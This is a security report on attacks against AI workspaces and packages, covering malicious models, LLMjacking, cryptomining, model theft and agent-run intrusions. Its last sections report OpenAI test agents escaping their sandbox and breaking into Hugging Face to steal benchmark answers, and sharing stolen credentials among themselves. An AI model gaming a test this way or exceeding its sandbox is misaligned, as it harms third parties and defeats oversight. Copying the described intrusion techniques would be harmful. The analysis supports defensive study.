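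The counts are approximate. Siddiq and colleagues identified most of these repositories by a tag or certain file names, and a file with the right name may not be essential to the model. Some models also appear on more than one platform. For example, OpenCSG grew suddenly in August 2024 after adding a feature for copying repositories from elsewhere.

The researchers then looked for weaknesses in the code. The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, of which 67,009 could run while a model was loading. Bandit, which looks for risky patterns in Python, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings there were about a minor issue with how programmers check their assumptions. Semgrep, a similar tool, flagged only 4.6%, but its findings were more serious. About 65% of the weaknesses it classified involved unsafe loading of saved objects, the problem with pickle.

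These results measure careless coding, so they can miss a malicious program that is carefully written. The researchers also ran four scanners of the kind Hugging Face uses, which found nothing in the code that runs during loading. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because those scanners mainly inspect model files and largely ignore the Python files beside them.

### Impostors on Hugging Face

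Users often judge a model by who published it, so attackers have a reason to impersonate trusted organisations. In another demonstration in MITRE's catalogue, a researcher created Hugging Face accounts in the names of real companies. Employees believed the accounts were official and asked to join. The researcher could then access the models they uploaded and replace them with malicious versions. If someone at the company loaded one, it could give an attacker access to the company's systems.

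A real attack in May 2026 used OpenAI's reputation in a similar way. The security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), a script in the repository downloaded a program that stole information from Windows computers. The attack worked only if the user ran the script after downloading the files.

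The repository was among the most popular on Hugging Face at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer believes someone inflated those numbers. The real number of victims is therefore unknown, and popularity is poor evidence that a repository is safe.

Other impostors were built to take computing power. The Russian-language report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) describes how researchers in October 2026 found many false copies of Qwen2, a Chinese language model, that mined cryptocurrency for an attacker. One of the most popular copies contained no neural network. The copies turned users' machines into hijacked workspaces without the attacker breaking into them.

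In November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published models that stole credentials when a user loaded them with custom code allowed. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the code ran before the software read any weights, so the attacker didn't need a working model. One of the fake models had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The platform disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. The malware was live, but the security company JFrog found no real victim.

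Model formats that don't use pickle can be risky too. GGUF is a popular format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file includes a template, a short script that arranges each prompt before the model reads it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security company malspark found five malicious GGUF models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November 2026.

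In two of the five models, the attacker had attached a remote access trojan after the weights, where the software that runs the model doesn't read. An altered template made the model begin every answer with a command for unpacking and running the trojan. The other three models instructed AI coding agents to download and run a script. Loading any of these files was not enough to start the malware, because a person or an agent with command-line access also had to run the model's output. People who downloaded the first two models before 26 November got the trojan without the altered template.

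The number of dangerous models on Hugging Face depends heavily on what counts as dangerous. Malspark found these five after scanning 3.27 million repositories. Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues across 51,700 models, according to The Next Web (2026). Those models were about 1.3% of the more than four million it examined. Malspark's count covers one format and only models it judged malicious, while Protect AI's includes models that are merely risky to load. Neither count measures the chance that a typical download contains malware, which also depends on which models people choose.

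### Container registries that strangers can change

A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run, sometimes including an AI model. Organisations store these images in a registry, and their machines download them from it. If Ines's cluster starts every training job from the same image, anyone who can replace that image can run code in all her jobs.

MITRE's catalogue includes an exercise in which researchers found more than 8,000 private registries exposed to the internet. About 70% of them also let strangers make changes. An attacker could take an image from such a registry, tamper with the model inside and put it back under the same name. The exercise did not show whether any attacker had done this.

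### The AI packages that attackers compromised in 2026

Attackers can spread malicious code more efficiently through Python packages than through fake models because many developers install package updates automatically. An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages, can reach thousands of machines before anyone notices. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of at least three AI packages, one of them twice.

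| Date | Package | Purpose | When the malware ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | LiteLLM 1.82.7 | Using models from many companies through one interface | When a program loaded the affected part |
| 24 March | LiteLLM 1.82.8 | As above | Whenever Python started |
| 11 May | mistralai 2.4.6 | Using Mistral AI's models | When a program loaded the package |
| 21 October | LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Using models from many companies through one interface | Whenever Python started |
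| November | Microsoft's Agent Framework, two versions | Building AI agents | Whenever Python started |

All of these were real attacks. The last column matters because Python can run certain files automatically every time it starts. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) explains that installing that version was enough to trigger the malware, even if the user never loaded LiteLLM in a program. Jupyter normally starts a new Python process for each notebook a user opens, so the malware would have had many chances to run in a workspace.

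According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the March malware looked for environment variables, keys for logging in to other machines, cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. An AI workspace often has several of these. The malware sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner the project used to check its code. Attackers had already compromised the scanner and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM. A compromised security tool can therefore give attackers access to a project if it runs in the same place as valuable credentials.

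LiteLLM's developers say the March versions were available for about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says about three hours. Snyk also reports that people and automated systems download LiteLLM roughly 3.4 million times a day, which works out to about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours. These are upper limits, since many of the downloads would have been of older, safe versions.

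People who had pinned LiteLLM to a clean release, meaning they had told their software to install only that release, were safe in March. Others could have installed LiteLLM without knowing it, because some tools for building AI agents include it. If Ines had installed one of those tools that morning, the malware could have reached her workspace even though she had never heard of LiteLLM.

The May attack on Mistral AI's package was part of a larger campaign. LiteLLM (2026) reports that attackers published malicious versions of two packages on PyPI and more than 170 on npm, a similar site for JavaScript. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral AI's models directly instead of through the company's package.

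*Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the November attackers hijacked Microsoft's official package for building agents. They published two malicious versions within 33 minutes. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that the malware targeted credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for services that build and release software. An attacker with credentials for a release service could then tamper with the victim's own packages.

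### Why LiteLLM's March safeguards failed in October

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers built a new release system with stronger checks and began signing their container images so that users could confirm who had made them. In October, the attacker used that system to build, sign and publish the malicious version, so the valid signature proved where the software came from but not that it was safe.

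The official container image, which was unaffected in March, was also compromised this time. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware again used Python's start-up files to steal credentials and could load further code from a remote server.

PyPI offered the October version for about two hours, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but there were probably fewer victims, because one automated system can download a package many times. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach.

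The attacker obtained working credentials. About four and a half hours after publishing the malware, they were trying stolen AWS keys to see which AI models each account could use. PyPI had stopped offering the package more than two hours earlier, but removing it did not cancel the keys. LiteLLM's developers told anyone who had installed the package on an internet-connected computer to replace every password and key that the computer could reach.

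In May, LiteLLM's developers accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. They noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token there that gave control of all LiteLLM's code repositories on GitHub.

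## What do intruders do with a workspace once they have it?

Most intruders that investigators have described wanted money. They mined cryptocurrency on the victim's machines, ran language models on the victim's account, or copied credentials to use or sell. A few had other aims, such as running AI where no AI company could monitor it, or stealing the victim's models.

### Mining cryptocurrency

A mining program repeats one calculation with different inputs until it finds a result that meets the currency's rules, and the network rewards the finder with new coins. GPUs suit many currencies because they can make thousands of attempts at once. Mining needs no data, so an attacker can start it on whatever machines they have. Mining on rented GPUs usually earns less than the rent, but an intruder can still profit because they don't pay it.

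At October 2026 prices, a machine with eight H100s costs about $526 a day to rent, whether it is training the owner's model or mining cryptocurrency for an intruder. Mining also delays any work the owner has waiting for those GPUs.

Several mining campaigns in 2026 targeted LiteLLM gateways, which are servers through which an organisation reaches models from many companies. The gateway holds the organisation's API keys, the credentials that let a program use a service. It doesn't need a GPU, because the models run elsewhere.

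Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, report for Microsoft that attackers exploited LiteLLM gateways, harvested credentials, set up ways to keep their access and mined cryptocurrency. According to Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure*, the attackers used two flaws, CVE-2026-42271 and CVE-2026-48710, to install the XMRig miner and copy API keys. XMRig is best known for mining Monero, a currency designed for ordinary processors, so attackers can make some money even from a server without a GPU, but the stolen keys were probably worth more than the mined coins.

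Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'Cryptomining can be a lucrative post-compromise activity in cloud environments'* that the security company Darktrace found attackers mining cryptocurrency through gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock. An intruder on such a gateway may also be able to run Bedrock's models at the owner's expense, so an owner who finds mining software can't assume the intruder did nothing else.

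The largest of these campaigns used malware called PoeLLM. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports that Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, had tracked it since April 2026. Most of the victims seemed to be running vulnerable versions of AI software such as LiteLLM or Ollama, a program for running models locally. LiteLLM's developers had released an update in April that probably fixed the vulnerability the attackers used.

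PoeLLM's operators hid the address of their control server in a two-stanza poem on GitHub. Infected machines worked out the address from four words in the poem, so the operators could move to a new server by editing it, which they did 11 times. Connections to GitHub attract little attention on a network used by many developers. An infected server could run up its owner's costs, and it also looked for other vulnerable machines and attacked them.

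*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login. One newly discovered flaw let an attacker open a session with a made-up token, and it worked on hundreds of gateways. Another gave a logged-in attacker root access to the machine. Wiz's honeypots also recorded real attacks, including mining and credential theft, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

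### LLMjacking

Sysdig calls LLMjacking "the new cryptomining", but it can cost a victim far more than cryptomining because the attacker is not limited to the victim's machines. Suppose Ines's execution role lets her use language models through Bedrock. An intruder in her notebook can send those models as many requests as the hospital's quota allows. The models run on Amazon's hardware, and the hospital pays for every request. If the intruder finds a long-term key with the same permissions, they can keep sending requests without the notebook.

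Attackers first need to know which stolen keys work. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes an early case in which attackers took cloud credentials from a web server with an old, unpatched flaw. Their script could check keys for ten AI services. In Bedrock, it sent a deliberately invalid request, and the type of error showed whether the key had access to the model. The test cost almost nothing because the model never produced an answer.

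The attackers also checked whether the victim was recording prompts. The resale software they appear to have used is designed to reject AWS keys from accounts that record them. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) reports that more recent attackers test a key by requesting a one-token answer. Providers bill by the token, a small unit of text, so such a short answer is unlikely to trigger a spending alert.

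The victim may not have enabled the models the attacker wants. In 2024, cloud customers had to request access to models, sometimes by filling in a short form, which Brucato considered a "speed bump" for attackers rather than a real security measure. CyberInsider reports that attackers were soon enabling models themselves.

Business Standard (2026) describes a more recent case from the security company CrowdStrike. In May 2026, an attacker had a long-term cloud key that could not reach the AI models, so they obtained temporary credentials, raised their own permissions and completed the access requirements in the victim's cloud console. They then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. An organisation that has never used a language model can therefore receive a large bill for one. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that in several of the incidents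 Google investigated, the victim had not previously activated the AI services.

Some attackers use the access themselves, and others sell it. Techzine describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, in which three connected groups found exposed AI services, checked that they worked and resold access to them. Honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. In November 2026 Google described a similar division of labour and called the resellers' gateways "LLM Mixers".

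One reseller, Jet Night, sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while legitimate equivalents typically cost $100 to $250. It passed nearly $1 million in model costs to one victim. Jet Night would have needed about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much, so the victim's loss was probably much larger than the reseller's income from that usage.

Another attacker avoided controls by creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud, a method Google calls "burn and rotate". Sugue reports that the attacker also watched the victim's billing page to see how much the attack was costing the victim.

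Demand for stolen AI accounts is growing. IT Brief Australia cites a Google report that average underground prices more than doubled in 2026. It adds that some credential-stealing programs now look for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which can contain API keys in plain text.

### What LLMjacking costs

Brucato's 2024 estimate of $46,080 a day was a calculated maximum, not an actual bill. Brucato assumed an attacker would use Claude 2 day and night in four of Amazon's regions, at the full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in each. At an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, that comes to $8 a minute per region. An attacker using the full quota would also have prevented the victim from using the model.

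| Date of report | Source | Cost to the victim | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Brucato | $46,080 a day | Calculated from prices and quotas |
| Later in 2024 | CyberInsider, citing Sysdig | Over $100,000 a day | Estimated for newer models |
| September 2026 | Duggan | About $600,000 over three weeks | One non-profit that evaluates AI |
| November 2026 | Google | Over $100,000 in a single day | Charges in individual incidents |
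| November 2026 | Google | Up to $1 million in total | Charges at some organisations before they cut off access |

The November figures come from Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on incidents that its Mandiant security business investigated. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies. At October's prices, $100,000 would rent about 190 machines with eight H100s each for a day, which helps explain why Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to mining.

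Duggan points out that Google doesn't give the number of victims or their total loss. Google chose to publish these large cases, so a typical victim may lose much less. Jet Night made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, but its bill of nearly $1 million probably built up over a longer period. If those requests had produced the whole bill, Google's headline figure for a single day would presumably have been much higher than $100,000.

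The harm can extend beyond the bill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole AI API keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The owner of a stolen key may therefore have to explain to investigators why its account was involved in an attack on another organisation.

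### Running AI inside the victim's cloud

When an attacker asks a commercial model for help with an intrusion, the company that runs the model receives the prompts and can investigate and close the account. An attacker can avoid sending prompts to any AI company by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on machines they control. If those machines belong to a victim, the attacker also doesn't have to pay for them.

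Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, reports that attackers have deployed open-weight models inside compromised clouds. Google suspects UNC6508, a group that it links to China, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). UNC6508 has spent several years targeting academic, medical and military research institutions. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, notes that the method uses the victim's computing power and reduces outside monitoring.

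Google only suspects that UNC6508 was responsible, but International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) presents the connection to China as established. The evidence for the practice itself is stronger, because Google says it observed the models in the victims' clouds.

The method has drawbacks for an attacker. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, and large models need several GPUs. The attacker avoids monitoring by a commercial model provider, but the victim can see new machines and unusual GPU use in its own cloud account, although a research institute that often starts large machines may not notice another.

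The accounts of the UNC6508 activity don't include what it cost the victims. Even a machine with eight H100s would add far less to a victim's bill than LLMjacking can. A spy probably cares more about staying hidden than about saving money. SiliconANGLE also describes an attacker who used an exposed GitHub token in April to start powerful GPU machines at a victim's expense, but it does not link the case to UNC6508 or say what the machines were for.

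### Stealing and altering models

Hawkins demonstrates how an intruder can use access to a workspace to steal or alter a model. The demonstrations were not criminal attacks, and each started with credentials that IBM's team had already obtained.

| Target | What the attacker could already do | What the team demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| A model in SageMaker | Read SageMaker's records and the account's storage | Finding and downloading the model |
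| The same model | Read SageMaker's records, and read and change the account's storage | Replacing a model file with one that runs the attacker's code |
| A model in Microsoft's Azure ML | Use a data scientist's account, obtained by phishing | Downloading a model and planting code in it |
| A SageMaker training machine | Change the project's code on another system | Taking control of the machine when it ran the altered code |

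The permissions in the first two rows are easy to underestimate. Read-only access is enough to steal a model, because a model is stored as files and anyone who can read them can copy them. The attacker could also alter the SageMaker model without permission to change anything in SageMaker itself. SageMaker's registry records where a model's files are, so the attacker only had to change the files in storage. The registry would still list the same model in the same place.

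In the last row, the attacking team never logged in to the workspace. It found a token for the company's code repository on a shared drive and used it to change a project file. Many companies' training machines fetch and run the latest code automatically, while at others data scientists do this by hand. The next run gave the team control of the machine, along with any credentials, code and training data on it.

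In his demonstrations, Hawkins used altered models to run code on other systems, but did not test whether an attacker could quietly change a model's predictions. His simplest example replaced the whole model file, so the model would presumably have stopped working and somebody would have noticed. He adds that an attacker could instead attach the code to the existing model.

Altering the weights would be harder to detect. Suppose an intruder retrains Ines's pneumonia model to miss the disease whenever an X-ray has a small mark in one corner. Only the numbers in the file change, and only slightly, so a scanner looking for malicious programs finds nothing. The model also passes the hospital's usual tests, because none of the test images has the mark.

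SiliconANGLE reports that Mandiant handled several extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers stole models, source code and prompts. In one case, they took a healthcare company's proprietary model and drug research, then demanded money to keep them private. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* adds that UNC6508 has targeted proprietary AI research in North America, so some thieves want the knowledge itself rather than a ransom.

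Neither account gives a ransom amount or specifies whether the attackers got in through a notebook or training machine. Model theft is well established. The routes that Hawkins demonstrated are plausible, but there is no confirmed case of criminals using them. The evidence that intruders deliberately tamper with a victim's model is weaker still, because it consists mainly of demonstrations.

### Do intruders use workspaces to attack AI models?

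MITRE's entry on AI Development Workspaces lists using computing power to prepare attacks on models as a possibility. Published accounts of hijacked workspaces offer little evidence of this. They describe cryptocurrency mining, stolen keys, resold model access and, in Google's account, AI running inside a victim's cloud. None appears to describe an intruder using a hijacked machine to train an imitation of another organisation's model or to search for inputs that would fool a model.

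The November 2025 intruder came closest to training a model in a hijacked workspace. They had a script for a GPU training notebook, but the script couldn't have trained a model as written, and nobody knows what the model would have been for. MITRE's catalogue includes a replication of GPT-2, but it involved no hijacking.

A lack of reports is informative only if someone would probably have noticed and reported the activity, and how likely that is depends heavily on the intruder's aim.

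| Aim | Strongest evidence | What is likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Campaigns across thousands of servers | Slow machines, high bills and traffic to mining pools |
| LLMjacking | Bills of up to $1 million | The bill |
| Stealing credentials | Many intrusions and honeypot recordings | Somebody using the credentials |
| Running AI in the victim's cloud | Google's observations, with a suspected culprit | Unexpected machines or GPU use |
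| Stealing models | Several extortion cases | The ransom demand |
| Altering models | Demonstrations | Possibly nothing until the model makes a harmful mistake |
| Preparing attacks on other people's models | No clear case | The attacker's files, if investigators examine them |

Suppose an analyst thinks intruders are equally likely to secretly alter ten models a year or none. If each alteration has a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of the ten is about 0.1%, so a year without reports would almost rule out tampering on that scale. If each has only a 5% chance, the chance of hearing about none is about 60%, and after a year without reports the analyst should still think there is a 37% chance that the tampering is happening. These numbers are invented, but for careful tampering 5% seems closer to the truth than 50%.

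The way researchers collect evidence also makes some aims easier to detect than others. A honeypot with fake credentials and a working processor can record theft and mining, but it rarely contains a model worth altering. Companies call in investigators when they receive a huge bill or a ransom demand, and a small change to a model causes neither.

There are also reasons to think that intruders don't often use hijacked workspaces to prepare attacks. Renting enough GPUs to retrain GPT-2 costs a few hundred dollars, and many attacks on models need less GPU time or none. An attacker who can afford that gains little by breaking into a hospital's workspace, where somebody might interrupt the work. An intruder can also sell stolen credentials immediately, whereas an imitation of a bank's fraud detector is useful only to someone prepared to defraud that bank.

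This argument is weaker when the attacker wants to alter the victim's own model, because that can't be done on a rented machine. Someone who wants a hospital's software to miss pneumonia has to reach the hospital's model or its training data. Spies and saboteurs have more reason than ordinary criminals to do this and to hide it.

Investigators usually infer an intruder's motive from what the intruder did on the victim's systems, but a thief who sells a key or access to a GPU cluster may not know what the buyer wants it for. Infosecurity Magazine reports that UNC6780, which SiliconANGLE blames for the March attack on LiteLLM, sells credentials for AI tools to other criminal groups. If a buyer used a stolen credential to prepare an attack on a model, the original theft would still look financially motivated.

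## What changes when an AI agent carries out the intrusion?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run a command, read the result and choose the next command without waiting for a person. Attackers had used language models to write code before 2026, as the intruder in the November 2025 attack on AWS probably did, but an agent also decides what to do with the results.

Two intrusions in 2026 left detailed records of what AI agents did. In May, an attacker apparently used an agent to copy a database. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to.

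### From a Marimo notebook to an internal database

On 10 May 2026, an attacker entered an internet-facing Marimo notebook through the terminal flaw that Marimo's maintainers had disclosed a month earlier. Sysdig's *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker found two cloud credentials on the machine and used them to get a private login key from AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's service for storing passwords and keys.

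The key gave the attacker access to a bastion, a gateway server that administrators use to reach an internal network. A file on the bastion contained a database password, which the attacker used to copy the structure and contents of an internal database.

| Time (UTC) | What the attacker did | Time since first connection |
|---|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | Connected to Marimo's terminal | |
| 18:24:14 | Began searching for credentials | 30 seconds |
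| About 18:38 | Left the notebook | 15 minutes |
| 19:26:31 | Used a stolen credential on AWS for the first time | 1 h 3 min |
| 19:26:52 | Began requesting the login key | 1 h 3 min |
| 19:30:30 | Logged in to the bastion | 1 h 7 min |
| 19:32:23 | Sent the last database query | 1 h 9 min |

Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but these times add up to about 69 minutes. For 48 of those minutes, the attacker did nothing that Sysdig could see. After first using a stolen credential, the attacker reached the database and copied it in less than six minutes. Clark also mentions a four-minute gap between the theft of the credentials and their first use, which contradicts the timeline. About four minutes passed between the first AWS request and the first login to the bastion, so Clark may have confused the two intervals.

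The attacker requested the login key 12 times in 22 seconds, although one request would have been enough. The requests went through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs at many locations, and reached AWS from 11 different addresses. A security tool that counts requests by address would have counted only one or two from each, but one that groups them by credential would have detected the burst, because the attacker had only two credentials.

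Clark doesn't name a victim. Sysdig had been running Marimo honeypots since April, so the database may have been a decoy.

### Was it an agent?

The attack was clearly automated to some extent, but it is harder to tell whether somebody wrote the commands beforehand or a language model composed them during the attack. Clark bases the case for a model on four signs from the bastion, though a skilled person with good scripts could have produced each of them.

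| Sign | Clark's explanation | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker chose six tables from a database that nothing on the bastion identified | A model guessed what such a database would contain | The attacker had just requested a list of the tables |
| One block of commands began with a note in Chinese meaning "see what else we can do" | A model's planning leaked into its commands | Programmers leave notes in their scripts |
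| The commands put separators between results, cut long results short and hid many error messages | A model had to read the output | A script that passes results to another program needs similar formatting |
| A password found in one step appeared in the next | A model read the result and reused it | A person can copy a password, and a script can extract one |

The choice of tables is weaker evidence than Clark suggests. Most of the table names match those in Langflow, a program for building AI workflows, but one of them, "credential", does not exist in any Langflow release. Clark concludes that a model guessed the name. However, the attacker had requested the list of tables eight seconds before opening that table, so they may have read the name there.

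Clark accepts that a person's script could include any one of the formatting habits, but considers all of them together decisive. However, the habits are not independent. Someone building a tool to feed results into another program would probably adopt several at once, so finding five is not much stronger evidence than finding two.

The pace is stronger evidence of an AI agent. The attacker opened eight sessions on the bastion in 113 seconds, from six addresses. Software can switch addresses automatically, and a person could paste in prepared commands that quickly. But a person would find it much harder to read each result, decide what to do with it and write the next commands in about 14 seconds, eight times in a row. A script could keep up, but its author would have had to anticipate what it would find on an unfamiliar server.

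A language model therefore probably chose the commands on the bastion. There is less evidence about who or what ran the earlier stages. The 48-minute pause would fit a person collecting the credentials and then starting an agent, and the commands don't rule out a person watching the agent work.

A company that runs the model has better evidence than the victim of how much of an intrusion the AI carried out, because it can read the prompts. Anthropic estimated that its model did 80–90% of the work in a 2025 espionage campaign, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Sysdig, by contrast, could see only the commands that reached the machines it was watching.

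### How OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's production systems. Hugging Face did not yet know which model the agent used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent receives software with a known flaw and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such tasks and turned off the filters it uses in its products. The attack on Hugging Face was not part of the task. The agents apparently inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and tried to steal them instead of solving the problems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, with GPT-5.6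 Sol playing a smaller part.

The agents escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their code packages. They then took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online for CyberGym, another set of security challenges for AI. According to OpenAI, the application did not require a login. The agents gained full control of the customer's container but did not compromise Modal's platform. They used this hijacked workspace as a base for the rest of the campaign.

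Both ways into Hugging Face went through a service that reads datasets uploaded by users and returns parts of them. OpenAI's agents found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, checked that the accounts could upload files, and shared the credentials with one another.

The agents' first way in was through HDF5, a format for large datasets that lets a file refer to data stored elsewhere. They uploaded HDF5 files that referred to private files on Hugging Face's own servers. The service opened the private files and returned their contents, including passwords, tokens and some of its own source code. The HDF Group's *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* explains that the format worked as designed, but that this feature becomes dangerous when strangers can choose the location a file refers to and the program reading it has access to secrets. noze's *Hugging Face publishes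 the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that Hugging Face restricted which internet addresses a dataset could refer to, but not which files on its own machines.

The second way in gave the agents more control, because it let them run their own code on a production worker, one of the machines that process datasets. Hugging Face's service used Jinja2, a tool that fills templates with data, and treated a field that should have been plain text as an instruction. The agents had learned how the service handled its input from source code they had already obtained.

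Hugging Face's first disclosure described both routes as ways of running code. The company published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the HDF5 route only exposed files. OpenAI's investigation reached the same conclusion.

### What the agents reached and what held

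The agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI. They ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

A credential with too many permissions made much of this possible. Hugging Face connected to its clusters through an internal service that had one powerful credential for several clusters. A set-up error had given the service's account full administrator rights, according to noze. Once the agents had stolen the credential, they didn't need to break into each cluster separately.

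Hugging Face and OpenAI describe the resulting access slightly differently. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, an MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article that follows Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the credential gave administrative authority in multiple clusters almost at once. OpenAI's technical report describes administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a highly privileged program that the agents started in another.

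The agents also found a key that let outside machines join Hugging Face's private network, and used it to register devices 181 times. Some controls limited the agents.

| Target | What the agents achieved | What limited them |
|---|---|---|
| Main production database | Nothing, after two attempts | The database accepts connections only from approved network addresses |
| Internal operational database | Read it, using a fixed password from the service's settings | Hugging Face found no changes and no sign of a large removal of data |
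| Cluster secrets, from one worker's temporary identity | Nothing beyond that worker and its machine | The identity had narrow permissions |
| Source code | Downloaded four private repositories and proposed a change to one | Hugging Face closed the proposal without merging it |
| Published software | No change that reached customers | Hugging Face checked its packages against the expected versions |

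The companies' accounts also differ over the proposed code change. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East says the change was apparently meant to make Hugging Face's automated build system run it and reveal more credentials, but controls blocked the attempt. OpenAI says the change triggered an automated process, which sent a signal to an outside address. Both could be true if the process ran but the controls kept it away from the credentials.

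OpenAI first said the models obtained the solutions "directly from Hugging Face's production database", but Hugging Face later said the models were kept out of its main production database. Later accounts describe the models taking solutions from private datasets, so OpenAI may have been using "database" loosely.

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to contain solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges. This limited loss is not strong evidence that Hugging Face's defences worked well, because the agents were looking for test answers. A criminal with the same access would probably have looked for customer credentials, private models or something else to sell.

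### How Hugging Face investigated

Hugging Face's security software uses a language model to sort alerts, and it combined several weak signals into evidence of a larger attack. But the system did not mark the alert as critical, so it did not immediately page on-call staff. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Staff eventually shut down the vulnerable service and cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

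Responders recovered some of the agents' logs from the hijacked application on Modal. They matched these with Hugging Face's records and reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. They counted 7,677 on 11 July, the busiest day, an average of one every 11 seconds. Most of the actions on 9 July took place before the agents entered Hugging Face.

The investigators first tried commercial language models, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the exposed credentials. GLM-5.2 helped decode material that the agents had compressed and disguised.

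The clean-up was extensive even though the agents took little. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The agents had left pieces of test code across its systems, and staff could not always tell this code from real malware, so they rebuilt any system they were unsure about.

Many agents took part in the attack, although Hugging Face's account refers to only one. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute that evaluates AI, found about 700 agents attacking the company directly. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, so one agent could use a credential that another had found.

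METR conducted its review with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their findings do not cover related behaviour that OpenAI traced back to May. Independent investigators later found tens of thousands of pieces of the agents' code in public web links. According to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own evidence.

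Agents almost certainly carried out this attack, because OpenAI ran the models and the victim and outsiders recovered matching traces. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face could tell that an agent was probably responsible but not who was running it. OpenAI linked its models to the attack only on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, while investigating an alert about its own network.

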